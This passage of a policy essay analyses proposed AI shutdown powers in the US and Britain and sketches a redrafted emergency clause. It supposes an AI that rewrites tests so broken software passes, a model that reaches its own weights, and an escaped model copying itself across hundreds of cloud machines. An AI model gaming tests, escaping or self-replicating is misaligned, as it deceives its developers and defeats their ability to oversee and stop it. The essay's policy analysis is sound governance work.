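- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

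The secretary can then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company must preserve the model's weights, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has obeyed, and CISA must verify that it has. Fines for disobeying an order can reach $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of maximum fines would equal its annual AI revenue.

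The bill is a clear improvement on the June letter to Anthropic. It lists grounds for a shutdown in advance, requires a proportionate response and keeps the weights safe so the company can restart the model later.

### When the secretary could act

The words "has occurred" could make the secretary's power to give orders come too late, because they tie it to a past event. Suppose CISA learns on Monday that a misbehaving model will probably black out a city on Tuesday. If deaths or damage are the only ground, the secretary has to wait for the blackout. Lieu's bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident, but only in the part about what companies should be able to do.

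In practice the secretary would rarely need to wait for the threshold of ten deaths to be met, because they could use the loss-of-control ground instead, which is very broad and requires no harm. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to repair some software, and the AI rewrites the tests so that the broken software passes. This could count as loss of control, because the AI arguably pursued a goal its developer did not intend. The proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown over such a case, but the secretary would be the first to decide what is proportionate.

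The bill's broad wording helps in the test case. The bill lists an AI's unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of lost control, so an escaped model would probably qualify before it hurt anyone.

The bill would probably not have covered the June dispute over Fable. Researchers at Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute had bypassed the model's safeguards in tests, and the bill excludes structured testing. Lutnick would still have had to rely on export law, which the bill leaves unchanged. An official who wanted to avoid the bill's conditions could try another export letter, as South African and British ministers chose easier statutes during the pandemic.

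A developer would also have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. In the test case the developer tells the government promptly, but the bill would let it wait the full 15 days while the model copied itself.

The secretary would both decide that an incident had happened and use the resulting power, which breaks Rossiter's second criterion. The secretary would also update the definitions of the covered companies and systems every year, and so could widen the power. Some flexibility is sensible, though, because any fixed figure for computing costs will soon be out of date.

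### How an order would end

Lieu's bill sets no end date for a shutdown order and requires no vote by Congress. The secretary must send Congress a report describing the incident, the determination behind the order and the actions ordered. The bill sets no deadline for this report, so a secretary could send it a year later without clearly breaking the law. The report also doesn't have to explain why the order should continue.

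The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force throughout, so a company that used its full 48 hours could be bound by it for a week without getting a reply. Keeping the order in force is reasonable if copies of a model are spreading, but treating silence as a refusal is harder to defend because it lets the secretary reject a request without giving a reason.

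The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, if it files within 60 days. The bill gives the judges no deadline. The same court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, and declined to pause the designation in the meantime. Only the company can use the bill's review procedure, so a hospital that had lost a model it relied on would have to find another legal route.

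As with Lutnick's letter, none of these omissions makes the first night's response faster.

The investigation powers have no end date either. CISA could issue subpoenas and conduct investigations under the act at any time, even without an incident. The bill does not limit the subpoenas to AI developers, so they could presumably reach cloud companies. The bill would therefore make part of Order B, the inspection of cloud providers, a permanent power. Companies' confidential submissions would be exempt from freedom of information laws. This protects trade secrets and descriptions of security flaws but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an investigation is still justified.

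The bill would not allow Order C, the halt to all large training runs. An order binds only "the covered entity at issue", so the secretary could not use one company's accident to stop the whole industry.

### A slower procedure for flaws that companies can fix

Michelle Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, starts from the June shutdown rather than a runaway model. Maldonado wants companies to have written notice, time to respond, defined timelines and a way to appeal.

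This procedure is modeled on how software companies already handle security flaws. The government would confidentially show the developer the jailbreak and give it a fixed period to repair its safeguards. Regulators would go further only if the repair failed, and could then restrict one dangerous ability or limit the model to approved users before shutting it down. Maldonado points out that Mythos came back on terms like these, so officials evidently had a narrower option.

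Maldonado would also make the government show that the dangerous ability is not already available in foreign models or in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If it is, shutting down an American model gives little protection and sends customers to systems that American officials can't switch off. This requirement makes sense for a jailbreak but not for an escaped model, which can do damage even if other models have the same abilities. Allowing time for repairs would also be dangerous in the test case, but Maldonado accepts an exception where there is a credible risk of catastrophe.

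The table compares the June order and the two American proposals with Canada's Emergencies Act, a working law that also lets the government act on the first day.

| | June 2026 order | Kill Switch Act | Maldonado's proposal | Canada's Emergencies Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No published standard | A covered incident "has occurred" | A severe ability not available elsewhere, usually after a failed repair | A national emergency that existing laws cannot deal with |
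| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Regulators | Cabinet |
| Maximum length | None | None | "Defined timelines", with no figures | 30 days for a public order emergency, unless extended |
| Legislative vote | None | None | None on individual orders | Both chambers, on a motion due within seven sitting days |
| Court review | Ordinary lawsuit | D.C. Circuit, with no deadline for a ruling | An appeals route | Federal courts |
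| Report | No written public finding | To Congress, with no deadline | Written notice to the company | Official inquiry afterwards |

Both American proposals offer the company notice or an appeal, but neither gives Congress a vote on whether a particular shutdown should continue. The company's interests can also differ from the public's. A developer that wants government contracts might quietly accept an unjustified shutdown, or agree to private conditions for ending it, as Anthropic did in June.

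### Britain's argument over a shutdown power

The British debate began before the June order. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, argued that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the centre's plan, which borrows from Britain's strategy for biological threats. Under it, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models during a crisis. Companies would have to report serious incidents and would join the government in regular exercises.

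The claim that powers are missing is too strong for the worst cases, since ministers could already make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act if an AI threatened serious damage. It is more convincing for the weeks before a disaster, because the act does not require AI developers to report near misses or build a way to shut their models down. Ministers can't quickly make up for a year of missed preparation by issuing emergency regulations.

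A year later, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed emergency shutdown powers as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They would have covered data centres as well as AI systems, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical national infrastructure.

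The British government rejected the call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). The government's main reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or was developed abroad (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). A month later, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, similarly said that models "distributed openly" make it impossible for Britain to isolate itself, though he also promised to legislate "wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

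The government is right about some cases. Britain can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and the most capable closed models mostly come from American companies. If British officials had thought Fable was dangerous, blocking it in Britain would not have stopped an attacker abroad from using it against a British bank.

But the government's argument does not rebut the case for shutting down machines in data centres, an important part of Clement-Jones's amendment. If copies of an escaped model are running in a British data centre, disconnecting the machines removes those copies whatever happens elsewhere. Other countries would also depend on Britain to do this, because their officials could not order a British company to act.

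After refusing the shutdown power, the government moved towards inspection and reporting. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that ministers were considering how the bill could address loss-of-control risks, for example by having organisations report near misses. He also announced work on a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation, which ministers draft under powers in an act, would come after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

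*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argued that the new clause would create a much larger power, letting ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their own models and impose sanctions on those that refused. The law could cover a developer simply because a British energy company or data centre used its model. Smith worried that the clause would delay British access to the best models, and cited research finding that developers already delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States.

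On this account, the clause resembles Order B and would belong to a permanent system of regulation rather than to an emergency. Permanent regulation can be a sound choice, because regulators need to understand AI systems before a crisis. But it makes the initial debate more important, since legislators may not have to vote on the power again. Smith's strongest complaint is that ministers introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, probably leaving one day to examine it.

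The clause does not seem to have settled the argument over shutdowns. Three weeks after it appeared, a House of Commons committee with members from three parties agreed a report listing ten gaps in Britain's AI safety system. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, includes a section called "Power to stop". The ten gaps include the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment, the lack of mandatory incident reporting, and weak controls on models that developers use internally before release. The AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, and the committee points out that this does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

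The committee wants decisions about acceptable risk to rest with a government that answers to Parliament. That accountability would be a weak safeguard for a shutdown power unless Parliament also had to vote on its use by a set date. Ministers answered to Parliament during the first lockdown, but the Commons didn't debate the rules until weeks after they took effect.

By the end of November the government's tone had changed. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript published by the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four principles Burnham set out for an international agreement. The first is that people must be able to tell when an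 AI is going wrong and step in. None of the four explicitly includes a legal power to order a shutdown, although stepping in may well require one if a company refuses.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and on 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said that the government "will pass" it. The bill brings data centres under security rules and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. For an escaped model, that deadline is far better than the 15 days in Lieu's bill, but it would apply only if the escape counted as a serious attack.

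### A redrafted emergency clause

Lieu's bill could keep its technical preparations and its duty to preserve the weights. The emergency clause needs more work. In outline, a new version could have these eight parts:

1. **Trigger.** CISA may act when it has written, reasonable grounds to believe that a model is running outside its developer's control or is about to do so. Nobody has to die first. Developers must report a suspected escape within 24 hours.
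2. **Activation.** A judge on call checks the grounds and the list of machines. If CISA cannot reach a judge within an hour, it may act and must apply to one within a day.
3. **Reach.** An order can bind the developer and anyone who owns or rents out a machine on the list, whatever their revenue. Companies that obey in good faith are not liable to their customers, and CISA pays those customers' losses from its own budget.
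4. **Limits.** CISA may isolate machines and seal copies of the model. It may not destroy the last copy, use the model for its own work or stop other companies' training runs.
5. **Expiry.** The power to issue orders ends after seven days. Each order ends seven days after CISA issues it.
6. **Vote.** Congress can extend the power for 60 days by passing a resolution that the president signs. The rules limit debate in both chambers so that a vote takes place before the seventh day ends. Later extensions need 60 percent of each chamber, and more if engineers have found no running copy since the last vote.
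7. **Evidence.** Within 48 hours, CISA gives all its evidence to a committee on which the opposition has a majority, as in Ackerman's scheme. The committee chooses independent engineers to examine it and publishes an unclassified summary before the vote.
8. **Review.** The developer, the owners of the machines and their customers can challenge an order in court, which must rule within 14 days. An inquiry that the government does not control reports within six months, even if the emergency ended in a day.

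A judge activates the power because a small group of senior members of Congress, the obvious alternative, probably could not activate an executive power on their own under the *Chadha* ruling. An executive official would be a poor substitute, since the president might be able to dismiss anyone who refused.

The vote avoids that problem, as any sunset clause does, because either chamber can end the power by doing nothing. The president could also end it by refusing to sign the renewal, which is acceptable for a power that the president's officials want to keep.

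Requiring a 60 percent vote from the second extension onward is a compromise. A simple majority is easier to assemble in the first week, when members may still be travelling and the facts are uncertain. After two months, the committee's engineers should have evidence that both parties can examine.

The clause would still need a companion rule covering other statutes. Without one, a president who lost the vote could immediately tell the commerce secretary to try export law instead. The act could forbid officials to use another emergency or export power to keep the same machines off for the same reason, unless Congress had approved it. A court would have to decide whether the reason was really the same, and some presidents would find a new one, but they would at least have to explain it.

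### Order A under the bill and the redraft

Suppose the developer discovers the escape on a Friday afternoon and traces the copies to 900 machines at three cloud companies. Two are large and also sell access to frontier models. The third is small, rents out chips and earns $40 million a year.

Under Lieu's bill, the secretary could order the developer to shut down its own systems, but that would not affect the copies elsewhere. The two large cloud companies might qualify as covered entities because of the models they sell, though their lawyers could argue that they only rent out the machines running the escaped copies. The small company earns far too little to qualify. The secretary could write a broader definition by rule, but not by Friday night. CISA might be able to subpoena the small company's records and learn exactly where the model was running, but it would not have the power to make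 the company switch it off.

Under the redraft, CISA takes its list to the judge at 8 pm. The judge removes 30 machines belonging to a hospital, because the evidence shows only that they share a network with a suspect machine. At 8:30, CISA orders the three companies to isolate the other 870. If the judge was wrong about the hospital, CISA can come back with better evidence an hour later.

The opposition-led committee receives the evidence on Sunday evening. On Tuesday, engineers find another copy of the model on twelve machines at a fourth company, including three from the hospital's network, and CISA issues a new order with the judge's approval. So when members vote on Friday, they will know that the model was still spreading four days into the emergency and that the first list was incomplete.

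If Congress extends the power, CISA has 60 more days to find copies and isolate them. It still has to issue a new order for each machine every week, which is tedious but stops a mistaken listing from lasting two months. If Congress votes no, or one chamber never votes, CISA can issue no new orders after 8:30 that evening. The first 870 machines can come back on, but the twelve found on Tuesday stay off until the following Tuesday. By then, prosecutors can ask an ordinary court to keep any machine offline if they can show it holds a copy.

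If Congress made a bad decision or the evidence arrived late, the weekly deadline could allow a copy that nobody had yet found among the 870 machines to start running again. The engineers could reduce that risk during the week by examining the machines, sealing one copy of the model for the court, and then having the companies erase and reinstall each machine before reconnecting it. Seven days should be enough for 870 machines with the companies' help. It might not be enough for 87,000, and CISA would then have to persuade Congress that it needed more time.

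The redraft would not apply to copies outside the United States. If forty of the machines were in Slough, a town west of London with many data centres, CISA could only ask their owner to disconnect them. A British minister could order the owner to do so under emergency regulations if the danger was serious enough, but the owner might have no tested way to isolate the machines without cutting off other customers. A British shutdown law would be useful in that case, even though it could not turn AI off outside Britain.
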